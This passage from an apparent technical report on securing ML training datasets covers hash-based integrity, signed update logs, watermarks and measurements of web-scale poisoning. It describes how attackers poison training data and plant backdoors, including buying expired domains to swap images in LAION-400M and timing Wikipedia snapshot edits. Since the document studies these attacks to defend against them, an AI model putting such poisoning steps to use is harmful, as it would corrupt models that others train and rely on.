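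The order of addition doesn't matter, so many processors can hash different parts of the data and add up their results. *Sentry* does this on graphics processors. The curator only has to keep the 2-kilobyte total, whether the dataset has a thousand records or a billion. *Homomorphic Hashing of Account State* (Prumo, Cesena and colleagues, 2024) proposed LtHash for the Solana blockchain for this reason, aiming to cover billions of accounts.

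According to Socket's page for the *lthash* package, an open-source implementation, adding the same record 65,536 times leaves the total unchanged, because each of the 1,024 numbers goes up by a multiple of 65,536. An attacker could use this to hide that many copies of a record. Including a unique identifier in each record's hash, like the 5 above, prevents this.

The identifier also protects against a version of the substitution attack. Suppose a dataset without identifiers contains a mislabelled record A and a sound record B. An intruder overwrites A on disk with a copy of B. When the curator replaces the overwritten record with a corrected one, the update subtracts B's hash instead of A's. The new signature is then valid for a dataset that still contains A and is missing B. If the hashes include identifiers, the total after this update matches no dataset that the intruder can feasibly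 construct, so the next full check fails.

The package's benchmark gives 9.7 microseconds per operation on a desktop processor. At that speed, the 43 million subtractions and additions for the monthly refresh would take about seven minutes, and hashing the whole dataset from scratch would take about three hours. That is slower than the tree. The total also provides no short proof that a particular record belongs to the dataset, and it can't be used to locate a change.

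### Append-only logs

All of these methods let a curator rewrite any record and sign the result. A user who wants evidence that the curator has not secretly changed past records needs an append-only log.

In a log, the leaves of the Merkle tree are entries in order of arrival, and nobody may replace one. A correction is a new entry, signed by whoever approved it, that might list the record number, old hash, new hash, date and approver. Applying all the entries in order produces the current dataset. *Atlas* (2025), a design for documenting how a model was made, works in roughly this way, with automated clients that sign descriptions of the changes to a dataset and submit them to the log.

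The log's operator shows that nothing old has changed with a consistency proof, defined by Laurie and colleagues for the public log of website certificates. Take the eight-leaf tree again and suppose that the log had six entries in January, L₀ to L₅. Its root was then

S = H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ C).

In February the log has eight entries and the root R. A user who kept S asks for proof that R extends it, and the operator sends three hashes: C, D and E. The user computes

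H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ C), which must equal S,

F = H(0x01 ‖ C ‖ D), and

H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ F), which must equal R.

Both roots are computed from the same E and C, which together commit to the first six entries. If the operator had altered d₂, the new tree would contain a different E, and no single value of E could satisfy both equations without a hash collision. The proof for a log of n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, so a log of a billion entries needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

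A consistency proof does not show that the new entries are good. It also compares only the two roots that a particular user has seen. A dishonest operator could maintain two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to the public and the other to a single victim. Laurie and colleagues say that users must therefore treat the log as a trusted third party, and leave the remedies outside their specification. Users can partly protect themselves by comparing roots with each other.

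Ali and Cassioli publish their roots on a public blockchain instead, which has no single operator but charges a fee for each entry. Anyone can register any root there, so the user still has to learn the curator's address from a reliable source.

### Old versions with valid signatures

A log does not stop someone from serving an old version of the data, and that version's signature stays valid. If the curator removes 48 false labels in March, an attacker who controls a download server can keep handing out the February version, which still contains them.

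Software distributors have the same problem, since an old release may contain a known security hole. The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, deals with it through version numbers and expiry dates. Its files describe software, but they can describe a dataset just as well. The user starts with a root file that lists the trusted keys, obtained from a reliable source, and then follows these steps:

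1. Download the timestamp file, a very short file that an automated service signs again at frequent intervals. It gives the version number and usually the hash of the current snapshot file. Check the signature, check that the version number is not lower than the last one seen, and check that the file has not expired.
2. Download the snapshot file, which lists the current version of every manifest. Compare it with the timestamp file and repeat the checks on signature, version and expiry.
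3. Download the manifest, which The Update Framework calls the targets file, and check it in the same way against the snapshot file.
4. Download the data and compare its hashes with the manifest.

Different attacks fail at different checks:

| Attack | What the attacker serves | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A version older than the one the user already has | The version number is lower than the stored one |
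| Freeze | The same version for months, while the curator publishes new ones | The timestamp file expires |
| Mix-and-match | February's labels with March's images | The snapshot file lists versions that belong together |

Someone downloading the dataset for the first time has no stored version number, so only the expiry dates protect them. If timestamps last one day, an attacker can pass off an old version as current for at most a day. Shorter timestamps protect better, but if the timestamp service is down for longer than a timestamp lasts, honest users cannot update either. An attacker who can intercept the connection can also block updates. The framework can't prevent this, but it lets the user detect that updates have stopped.

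The timestamp key must be kept on a networked computer, where it is easier to steal. A thief could use it to keep declaring an old snapshot current until the snapshot file expires, but could not change the data. A thief who also gets the other keys can publish a very large version number, so that every later genuine update looks like a rollback. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the curator replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys, and the user's software then discards the version numbers it stored for the timestamp and snapshot files.

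Researchers who want an old version, for instance to reproduce an earlier result, should request it by its hash so that the server doesn't determine which version they get.

### Deleting records

Privacy requests and copyright takedowns require curators to remove records, but an append-only log is designed to prevent deletion. The NSA guidance recommends a signed append-only database where feasible, though it adds that curators may need to delete older material.

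Before deleting a person's records, the curator has to find them, but datasets often lose the link between text and author during processing. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a tool that records who wrote each training line as the pipeline outputs it. In a test on 219,555 Wikipedia pages, removing whole datasets to satisfy a request would have deleted up to 101 times as much as necessary, compared with 1.3 times using the line-level records. To prevent accidents, the tool marks an author's lines as revoked before it lets an operator delete them. It can also restore deleted lines from an archive, so a curator who has promised permanent deletion must erase the archive too.

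The usual way to allow deletion with a permanent log is to log only hashes and store the contents elsewhere. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) does this with records of training runs, publishing a single Merkle root and keeping the records private. For a dataset, the curator would delete a record, append a withdrawal entry to the log, and sign a new root for the remaining records.

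A Merkle tree makes deletions less disruptive. If the curator deletes d₅ but keeps its leaf hash L₅, users can still check the other seven records against the old root. If the curator had signed one hash of the whole file instead, users couldn't check the old signature after even one deletion.

Hashes are poor at hiding data that someone can guess. A processor core computing five million hashes per second could try all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in 33 minutes. A name or a diagnosis may be even easier to guess. Xue's tool identifies each author by the SHA-256 hash of their name and email address. If such identifiers went into a public log, anyone with a mailing list could test which people on it had contributed, even after the curator had deleted everything else about them.

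Keeping the individual hashes private is not always enough. If a curator publishes an LtHash total before and after removing one record, the difference between the totals is that record's hash:

LtHash(D) − LtHash(D′) = h(5, record).

An outsider can then test guesses against it. An outsider who has the rest of the dataset can also test guesses against a Merkle root by recomputing the root with each guess filled in.

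The standard remedy is to add a long random value r to each record before hashing it, so that the leaf becomes

L = H(0x00 ‖ r ‖ d).

Each record gets its own r, and the curator deletes r along with the record. Without r, nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses about the record. Users need r to verify the record while it is in the dataset, so some may keep it, but they could also have kept the record itself.

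Deletion causes other problems that random values don't solve. An investigator trying to find out why a model misbehaves may find only a hash where the relevant record used to be. An attacker could send false takedown requests to destroy evidence or remove accurate records on some subject, so deletions need approval as much as additions do. A rollback attack can also restore deleted records, which is another reason to use expiry dates. And deleting a record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Some methods make a model unlearn particular data. In Xue's tests on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, these methods did less damage to the model's other abilities when they targeted the author's actual lines than when they targeted the same number of random ones.

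### Who approves a change

The NSA guidance says the person who makes a revision should sign it. This works well for an amended statute, which a lawyer can read and compare with the official text. But a person who signs a refresh of 21.5 million records can have read only a tiny part of it.

Most large refreshes will therefore carry automatic signatures, like those of the processing stages in Dahme's pipeline or the clients in *Atlas*. One objection is that the signature would then only record custody. It would show which system handled the data and that the data has not changed since, but nobody would have judged the contents.

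A recent attack on software packages supports the objection. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for documenting how software is built, analysed a case in which attackers ran their own code inside an automated release process and published 84 malicious packages. All of them carried valid signed statements of origin, which were accurate because the packages had come from the official build system. A pipeline that automatically signs every refresh could likewise give poisoned data a valid and accurate statement of origin.

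Automatic signatures still expose later changes and help investigators trace bad batches. If the pipeline signs only data that has passed specified tests, and includes the results in what it signs, users can also see which tests the data passed. How useful this is depends on the tests. The objection applies equally to a manager who signs a batch unread, although a manager's key can stay offline, where it is harder to steal.

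The Update Framework sensibly lets automated systems sign timestamps with online keys, but those keys must not be the ones users ultimately rely on for the files themselves. For a dataset, the pipeline would sign each batch as a record of custody, and people with offline keys would approve the release after reviewing the test results and a list of unusual changes. The framework also allows signing authority to be delegated for only some of the files. The legal team's key could be valid only for statutes, so that a thief who stole it could not approve changed photographs.

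The curator can also require several signatures. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any one key, and the thefts are independent, a rule that two of three people must sign reduces the chance of a forged approval to

3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the three people approve independently. If all three approve the release based on the same automated report, an attacker who gets poisoned records past that report will receive three genuine signatures without stealing a key.

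## Experiments with watermarks in training data

Signatures, manifests and logs are stored in separate files, and nobody can check a dataset that has lost them. A watermark is part of the data, so it goes wherever the data goes. Fragile watermarks reveal tampering because they break when someone alters the data, while traceable ones survive and so reveal stolen copies and unauthorised training.

Most experiments on dataset watermarks test traceable marks, which are meant to show who owns a dataset or who used it. The results bear on tampering only indirectly, because these marks are designed to survive attacks, and a mark that survives an attack does not show that the attack took place.

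### A fragile mark in the order of the rows

Hiding a mark in a photograph is easy because small changes in brightness don't matter. In a table of names, labels or dates, any change to a value makes it wrong. Li, Swarup and Jajodia (2004), in *Tamper Detection and Localization for Categorical Data Using Fragile Watermarks*, proposed a mark for such tables that leaves every value alone. A US patent on a scheme of the same design, *Fragile watermarks* (2010), hides the mark in the order of the rows. The curator has a secret key K and proceeds as follows:

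1. Hash K together with each row's unique identifier. The result, divided by the number of groups g, leaves a remainder that assigns the row to a group. Without K, nobody can tell which rows belong together.
2. List the rows of each group in the order of these hashes and pair them off.
3. Hash K together with all the values in each row, then hash the results for the whole group into one group hash.
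4. Take one bit from the group hash for each pair of rows. These bits are the group's watermark.
5. Store each pair so that its order matches its bit. For a 1, the row with the larger hash comes first, and for a 0 it comes second.

To check the table, someone with K repeats the first four steps, reads the bits from the stored order, and compares the two sets of bits group by group.

Suppose a group has eight rows, or four pairs, and an intruder changes one label from "truck" to "car". This changes the row's hash and therefore the group hash, which produces four new bits that are effectively random. They match the stored order with a probability of 1 in 16. In general, a group of v rows misses a change with a probability of about 2^(−v/2). Groups of 40 rows would miss about one change in a million, but would locate a change only to within those 40 rows. *A Fragile Watermarking Scheme for Detecting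 Malicious Modifications of Database Relations*, a follow-up by Guo, Li and colleagues, reported a mark that can also characterise the change, and that in the worst case narrows it down to a group.

### Updating a marked table

Agrawal and Kiernan (2002), in *Watermarking Relational Databases*, listed the properties that a mark in a database table should have. One is incremental updatability, which means that when the owner adds, deletes or changes rows, only the marks on the new and changed rows should need recomputing.

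Agrawal and Kiernan's own scheme, designed for proving ownership, meets this requirement because each mark depends on a single row. A keyed hash of the row's identifier determines whether to mark the row, which numeric column to use, which of the last few binary digits to set, and whether to set it to 0 or 1. The columns have to tolerate small errors, as in their example of weather data with temperatures accurate only to about half a degree.

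If the owner marks one row in 1,000 of a table with a million rows, there are about 1,000 digits to check. An unrelated table would match about 500 of them by chance, and fewer than 1% of unrelated tables would match more than 537. A stolen copy matches nearly all 1,000. But this mark is useless against tampering. An attacker who altered 48 rows, as many as in Dahme's smallest attack, would probably not change any marked digits, and even if 48 of the 1,000 marks were lost, the owner's test would still be clearly positive.

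The row-order scheme meets the requirement only at the level of groups. Changing one row means re-marking its whole group. If the curator refreshes 2% of the rows at random and the groups have 40 rows, the share of groups that change is

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%.

The curator has to check each of these groups before re-marking it, or any change an intruder has already made will get a valid mark. Other designs handle updates worse. According to *Fragile watermarks*, an earlier ownership scheme that spreads each bit over a whole subset of rows is unsuitable for tables that need frequent updates, because re-marking takes a lot of computation. Pérez Gort and Cortesi (2025), in *A robust scheme for securing relational data incremental watermarking*, returned to the problem more than twenty years after Agrawal and Kiernan set it out.

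### Compared with a signed hash

The patent's case for fragile marks is that the signature schemes of the time could detect a change but not locate it. A signed Merkle tree can now detect a change and identify the individual record that changed. The remaining advantage of fragile marks is mostly convenience, since they need no manifest and can be checked without a copy of the original.

The watermark is far less secure than SHA-256, although a miss rate of one in a million is good enough for catching accidental changes. The same key makes and checks the mark, so a curator who lets the public check the table also lets the public forge the mark. Shuffling the rows breaks the mark in almost every group without changing any data, and training programs routinely shuffle rows.

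Refreshing the data adds another weakness. The group hash doesn't depend on the date, so January's version of a group is still valid in February. An attacker with both versions could put back an outdated group if they could work out which rows belong to it. The rows that moved when the curator re-marked the table are a clue. Including a version number in every hash would prevent this, but the curator would then have to re-mark every group at every refresh.

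An ideal watermark would survive legitimate updates to the data but break when someone tampers with it. Researchers have tried something similar for trained models. Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024), in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, describe a "semi-fragile" mark that survives light editing of a model, such as removing unimportant connections, but breaks when someone implants a backdoor. They note that its settings are hard to choose because which changes count as benign or malicious depends on the situation. The problem is probably harder for datasets, because the data values don't show whether the curator approved a change.

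### Testing whether a model learned from marked data

A dataset owner who suspects that a company trained a model on the data without permission usually can't inspect the training set, but a traceable mark lets the owner test the model instead. The owner adds a secret mark to part of the dataset before releasing it, and later compares the model's answers to inputs with and without the mark. The null hypothesis is that the model never learned from the marked data, in which case the mark should make little difference. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the owner rejects the null hypothesis.

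Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced an early version, "radioactive data", in 2020. According to *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the method slightly shifts the features that a model extracts from the marked images, keeps their labels correct, and uses a statistical test after training to check for the shift.

In *X-Mark*, Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026) applied the approach to CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They trained a neural network to add a different faint pattern around the chest area of each image. They then marked 10% of the images labelled "No Finding" (no visible disease) and trained a classifier on the whole dataset. The labels stayed correct, but the classifier learned to associate the patterns with healthy patients.

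For the test, the researchers took 100 X-rays without the "No Finding" label, added the pattern, and measured how much the classifier's probability for that label rose. The null hypothesis was that it would rise by no more than 0.25. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.

| Model | Pattern added | Average rise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
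| Trained on the marked data | The owner's | 0.84 | 10^−53 |
| Trained on the marked data | A different one | about 0 | 1.0 |
| Never saw the marked data | The owner's | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The test detects the classifier trained on the marked data, but the bottom row shows that it could also flag an innocent model. The pattern moved the innocent model by 0.26 on average, slightly more than the margin of 0.25, and the model passed only because 100 images are too few to establish such a small excess. If the average stayed the same, a test with roughly 5,200 images would typically flag the innocent model. A larger margin would fix this here, but an owner would need to test several unmarked models to know how large to make it.

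Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false accusations and suspect that the pattern resembles features that any X-ray classifier learns. However, they claim in their abstract that their method has a 12% lower probability of false positives than an earlier one. The 12% is the reduction in the average rise, from 0.29 to 0.26, not in the probability of a false positive.

### A mark that survives regeneration

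Someone who steals a marked table could train a generative model on it and publish the model's output instead. The new rows are statistically similar to the old ones, but none is a copy, so marks on individual rows disappear. *RaMark* (Che, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mark designed to survive this.

They hide it in a relationship between columns. The owner picks two secret directions, each a weighted combination of the numeric columns, and computes two numbers u and v for every row. While generating the synthetic table that will be released, the owner steers the rows towards the curve

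v = sin(2πωu),

where ω is a secret frequency. To detect the mark, the owner sorts the rows into narrow bins by u, averages v within each bin, and measures how strongly the averages oscillate at ω. Any generative model that learns the relationships in the table well should learn this one too.

The experiments used a particle-physics table with 28 columns and a house-price table with 16. Che and colleagues limited the loss of usefulness from marking to one percentage point, and simulated a service with 100,000 owners, each with a different key. For each of 50 marked and 50 unmarked tables, they took the highest detection score over all the keys. They report the results as AUC, the probability that a marked table scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for the particle-physics table:

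| Model used to regenerate the table | Usefulness afterwards (F1) | AUC, RaMark | AUC, best of seven other marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.685 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| TabDiff | 0.680 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| CTAB-GAN+ | 0.639 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| TVAE | 0.605 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The marked table had an F1 of 0.704, so the models that weakened the mark most also did the most damage to the data. The house-price table shows the same pattern. The two best results came against diffusion models, which RaMark also uses to create the mark, so the lower figures may better indicate how the mark would hold up against an attacker who uses another kind of model.

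Che and colleagues call this a retraining attack, but unlike retraining after a refresh, it adds no new records to the data. Their tests of deleting and inserting rows are closer to a refresh. In those tests, RaMark again had the highest or nearly the highest AUC of the eight methods, although the inserted rows contained random values instead of real new records.

They also prove that if a changed table stays statistically close to the marked one, the oscillation is likely to stay close too. They take this to mean that an attacker must either keep the mark or ruin the data. But in a field where the data drifts, a legitimate update also moves the table away from its old statistics, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that the mark will survive.

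### Marks that declare a deliberate alteration

Some data owners, such as artists or companies, deliberately poison their own data. They may add faint noise to pictures so that models trained on them without permission learn nothing useful. The noise would also harm the models of licensed users who don't know about it. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) proposes a watermark that lets these users detect that the data has been altered.

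The mark works by adding up many tiny changes. A picture consists of d brightness values between 0 and 1, and the key ζ is a list of plus and minus ones. The owner moves q of the values by a small amount ε, up or down according to the key. The detector computes

ζ·x = ζ₁x₁ + ζ₂x₂ + … + ζ_d x_d

and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. The mark adds qε to this sum. In an unmarked picture the random signs mostly cancel, leaving a sum that typically varies by something like √d. The mark therefore stands out once q is well above √d/ε.

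This covers the setting where a third party marks data that someone else has already poisoned. If the poisoner also adds the mark, the noise can stay off the q marked values and the key can ignore all the others. The sum then varies by only about √q, and q needs to be well above 1/ε². For a separate key per picture, the exact conditions are

third party: q > (1/ε) · √(2d · ln(1/ω))

poisoner: q > (2/ε²) · ln(1/ω)

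and they guarantee that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one with a probability of more than 1 − 2ω. With one key for the whole dataset, similar lengths are enough for most pictures. A poisoner who adds both must also keep q below the order of √d divided by the strength of the poison, because every value set aside for the mark is lost to the poison.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 3,072 brightness values each. The table shows the results for a backdoor attack called Narcissus.

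| Marked values | Third party: AUC | Third party: backdoor success | Poisoner: AUC | Poisoner: backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 95.0% | – | 95.0% |
| 500 | 0.951 | 93.1% | 0.997 | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 92.4% | 0.999 | 92.0% |
| 2,000 | 1.000 | 90.4% | 1.000 | 22.5% |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 90.0% | 1.000 | 9.8% |

The pattern fits the theory, but the theory's guarantees are too loose to be of much use at this scale. The experiments used ε = 8/255 for the noise that makes pictures unlearnable. At that strength, a 90% guarantee for a third party requires about 4,300 marked values, more than a picture contains, but in practice 2,000 were enough for an AUC of 0.999. The experiments are therefore a better guide than the guarantees to whether the mark is reliable.

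Watermarking unpoisoned photographs also lowers the accuracy of a model trained on them, whereas signing them would not. With 1,000 marked values and ε = 16/255, the strength used in the table, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.9%, and with 2,000 it fell to 90.3%.

The scheme assumes that whoever poisons the data wants authorised users to know it is poisoned. A malicious poisoner would leave out the watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't show whether the data is safe. Finding a watermark doesn't show that the data is unchanged either, because the detector checks only the images, and an attacker could change every label without affecting the result.

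Zhu and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they use conventional tools to check integrity and the watermark to carry the message. In their example, a company releasing dashcam footage publishes a SHA-256 hash so that recipients can verify the files. To guard against forgery, the company can add an HMAC, a keyed hash of each picture and its identifier, stored in a separate file.

### How refresh weakens a traceable mark

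Suppose that the owner's test produces a score, measured in standard deviations above what chance would produce, and that every marked record contributes an equal and independent piece of evidence. With n marked records, the signal grows in proportion to n and the random variation in proportion to √n, so the score grows with √n. If the curator replaces 10% of the records each month, chosen at random, with unmarked ones, the score after t months is

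S(t) = S(0) · √(0.9^t).

| Months | Marked records left | Score | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |
| 6 | 53% | 4.4 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 12 | 28% | 3.2 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 24 | 8% | 1.7 | 1 in 22 |

A score of 3.2 is still good evidence against a single suspect, but it is too low for a service like the one in the RaMark experiments, which compares a dataset with 100,000 keys and would get about 70 false matches on average at that score. At a monthly replacement rate of 2%, the score would still be 5.3 after one year and 4.7 after two.

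The square root is a fairly optimistic assumption because it means that the unmarked replacements don't interfere with the test. They do interfere in Agrawal and Kiernan's scheme, because the detector can't distinguish new, unmarked rows from marked ones, so it checks them too and gets random results. The score then falls in proportion to the share of marked records and reaches 1.7 after 12 months instead of 24 months.

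The curator can prevent the fading by marking new records at the same rate as the old ones. This takes little work for a keyed mark on individual rows, but with a mark like X-Mark's, the curator would have to run the pattern generator on every new batch and perhaps retrain the generator once the images have drifted.

How long a watermark lasts inside a model is less predictable, because developers often update a model instead of retraining it from scratch. The watermark then fades only as fast as the model forgets it. Mixing old data into the updates generally works well against forgetting, so it might preserve the watermark too.

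Kulkarni and colleagues tested continued training by taking the classifier that had learned their pattern and training it for up to 100 more epochs, or passes through the data, on a random 10% of the unmarked images. The pattern still worked almost as well as before. But they froze the convolutional layers, which extract image features, and updated only the fully connected layers at the end, so the part of the network that recognises the pattern could not change. The extra images also came from the same dataset, so there was no drift. The result shows that a light adjustment doesn't remove the mark, but a real refresh would normally update the whole network on newer data.

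### Copying and removing marks

Agrawal and Kiernan describe two ways to claim someone else's table. In an additive attack, the thief adds a second watermark, so both parties can show one. Gupta and Pieprzyk point out in *Reversible and Semi-Blind Relational Database Watermarking* that Agrawal and Kiernan's own scheme is vulnerable to this. In an invertibility attack, the thief tries random keys until one matches. If the test accepts 1% of unrelated tables, this takes about 100 attempts, so a threshold reasonable for one honest test is far too lenient in a dispute. An owner can defend against both attacks by recording a hash of the key in an append-only log before releasing the data, so that the log shows who had a key first.

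An attacker could also copy the mark of Zhu and colleagues onto clean pictures to convince authorised users that the pictures were poisoned. Zhu and colleagues prove that a randomly chosen key detects nothing, but averaging the pictures can reveal the mark when the whole dataset carries the same one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the brightness of a given point typically varies by about 0.25 from one photograph to the next. Comparing the average of 50,000 marked photographs with that of 50,000 clean ones from the same source would reduce this variation to about 0.0016, while the mark at ε = 16/255 shifts the average by 0.063, some 40 times as much. Only users who check the HMAC would discover that the mark had been copied.

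Watermarks can often be removed too. Zhu and colleagues tried diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and has a generative model clean it up. Detection fell to an AUC of between 0.52 and 0.54. They reply that purification also destroyed the poison, so there was no poisoning left to disclose. That is a fair answer for their purpose, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to trace ordinary data. In the backdoor experiments, models trained on the purified pictures still reached about 93% accuracy, so a thief could probably remove this kind of watermark and keep most of the data's value.

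X-Mark held up better in its own tests. Kulkarni and colleagues pruned up to 98% of the units in the last convolutional layer, and the classifier still labelled the marked X-rays "No Finding" every time. But its ordinary accuracy fell as they pruned, and a broken classifier that labelled every X-ray "No Finding" would also get a perfect score on this measure. Kulkarni and colleagues cite two 2025 evaluations in which existing ownership marks remained vulnerable to evasion.

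### Are these marks a form of poisoning?

X-Mark trains a classifier to label a sick patient healthy whenever a certain pattern is present. This fits the definition of poisoning, though it isn't tampering, because the owner approves the marked images. A hospital that trained on the dataset with permission would get the same backdoor as someone who stole it. Anyone who obtained the pattern generator could use it to hide disease in an X-ray from the classifier. The survey *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* raises the same objection to backdoor watermarks in general.

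One response is to make the trigger's effect unpredictable. The model still makes mistakes on marked inputs, but an attacker can't choose which ones. This limits the harm, but it can also weaken the mark. When Kulkarni and colleagues tried a method of this type on the X-rays, it changed the classification of only 22% of the test images, compared with 100% for X-Mark.

Domain watermarks are a more convincing solution because they don't teach a model a wrong answer that an attacker could trigger. The owner finds a style of image that ordinary models tend to misclassify, and adds training examples that teach a model to classify it correctly. The owner can then detect use of the dataset from a model's unusually good performance on that style. The weakness of this method is that it assumes other models will keep misclassifying those images. A better model, or one trained on more varied data, might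 classify them correctly without having been trained on the dataset, and the owner would accuse the wrong developer.

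## Measurements of how fast public datasets stop matching their hashes

Signing works less well for image datasets that are only lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists more than five billion addresses, each with a caption. A signature would cover the list but not the pictures, which can change before a user downloads them.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) is the main measurement of how much the data users download comes to differ from what the curator saw. Its figures describe the web of 2022 and 2023. According to the paper, curators publish lists of links rather than the data itself for practical reasons. The images in LAION-5B, for example, take up several hundred terabytes, other people own the copyright in many of them, and some raise privacy concerns.

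A curator can prevent split-view poisoning by adding a SHA-256 hash of the picture to each entry, so that users can discard any download that doesn't match, provided nobody tampered with the picture before it was hashed. But users also lose every picture that changed for a harmless reason.

### How many pictures still matched

Carlini and colleagues could measure that loss for Conceptual Captions (CC3M) because they had the original files from 2018. In 2023 they downloaded the files again from the same addresses and compared the hashes.

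| CC3M | Images | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original download, 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online, 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online with the same hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

Dead links account for only a small part of the loss. The other 1.8 million pictures were still online, but their files had changed. Re-encoding, resizing or cropping a picture changes its hash, as does replacing it with a sharper copy. The study doesn't break the 1.8 million down by cause.

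If the losses had come at a steady rate, about 20% of the remaining matches would have disappeared each year, and half would have been gone after a little over three years. Dead links alone would have removed about 2.5% a year. Measurements at only two points in time can't show whether the rate was steady.

Nobody had saved the original files for LAION-400M, a 2021 list of 408 million captioned images, so the team compared image embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, and similar pictures get similar numbers. A picture counted as changed if its similarity to the original was below 0.99, where 1 means identical. By April 2022, five months after the release, 175 million pictures had changed, and by August the total was 183 million. About three quarters of the 5.6 million domains on the list had at least one changed picture.

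The increase between April and August is oddly small. If pictures had kept changing as fast as in the first five months, the August figure would have been around 260 million. Part of the initial difference may therefore have a one-off cause, such as software that resized or compressed the pictures differently before computing the embeddings. The CC3M result is better evidence of how fast files change, although it covers a much smaller dataset.

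### What control of a dataset cost

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of a dataset someone could control by buying expired domains. In May and August 2022, they looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups reported that the name did not exist. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and simulated buying the ones with the most pictures per dollar.

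| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
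| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

At July 2023 prices, the expired domains hosting 0.01% of each dataset cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of it. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, long enough for some of the domains to expire.

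An attacker who buys a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. To test whether changing the pictures is enough to manipulate a model, the team trained OpenCLIP, which learns to match pictures with text, on a copy of LAION-400M they had poisoned. To make the model label an unrelated picture as an apple, they found 1,000 entries with "apple" in the caption and a picture hosted on a domain that was for sale, and replaced all 1,000 pictures with the unrelated one. The attack worked for six of the ten labels they tried. In a second attack, they put harmless pictures next to captions that LAION had marked as unsafe. The safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then misclassified nine out of ten of those pictures as unsafe.

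Each target needed 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for each of the two attacks cost less than $1,000. The success rates are rough because they come from ten targets each and a single training run. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%, and even 26% would be worrying for an attack this cheap.

The attack also works only if people download the data after the attacker has bought the domains. The team bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests. It counted a download only when one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains and at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. By this strict test, people downloaded CC3M at least 29 times a month and LAION-400M at least 10 times. Over six months, the team counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. In *Poisoning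 web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk on the study, Carlini told anyone who had recently downloaded one of the datasets, "you have trusted me not to poison you". The team had answered every request for a picture with an error message.

### The search for real attacks

Since the attack was cheap and had been possible for years, somebody might already have carried it out. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different pictures.

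The researchers checked every domain in CC3M with more than ten pictures. When they compared pictures by visual similarity, one domain fitted the pattern. It belonged to a speculator who answered every picture request with an advertisement. Comparing exact hashes turned up two more domains, both false alarms. Their registrations had briefly lapsed, but the owners were the same and had only re-encoded their pictures. In LAION-400M, no domain fitted the pattern. The researchers also inspected a random sample of a few thousand domains and the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found nothing malicious.

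This is fairly good evidence that nobody had bought domains to poison these two datasets on a large scale. It doesn't rule out an attacker who broke into a website without buying it, an owner who turned malicious, or someone who served poisoned pictures for a few weeks between the team's downloads.

The hashes contributed little to these findings because a mismatch doesn't show whether a change was malicious. The team needed ownership records and had to look at the pictures to judge that. Innocent changes also greatly outnumber those that any plausible attack would make. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 2,600 pictures in CC3M. Replacing all of them would have accounted for only about one in 700 of the changed pictures.

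### A Wikipedia snapshot can be intact and still poisoned

Hashes do not protect against frontrunning, the attack on Wikipedia's snapshots. Many developers rely on these snapshots because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site. In 2022, Wikipedia took a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copied the articles in order of ID number, which took nearly a day in all.

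An attacker needs to know when the program will reach a particular article. Wikipedia published the start time, and the programs ran at almost the same speed every time. If t₀ is the start of the current snapshot and tᵢ the moment when the program copies article i, then

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

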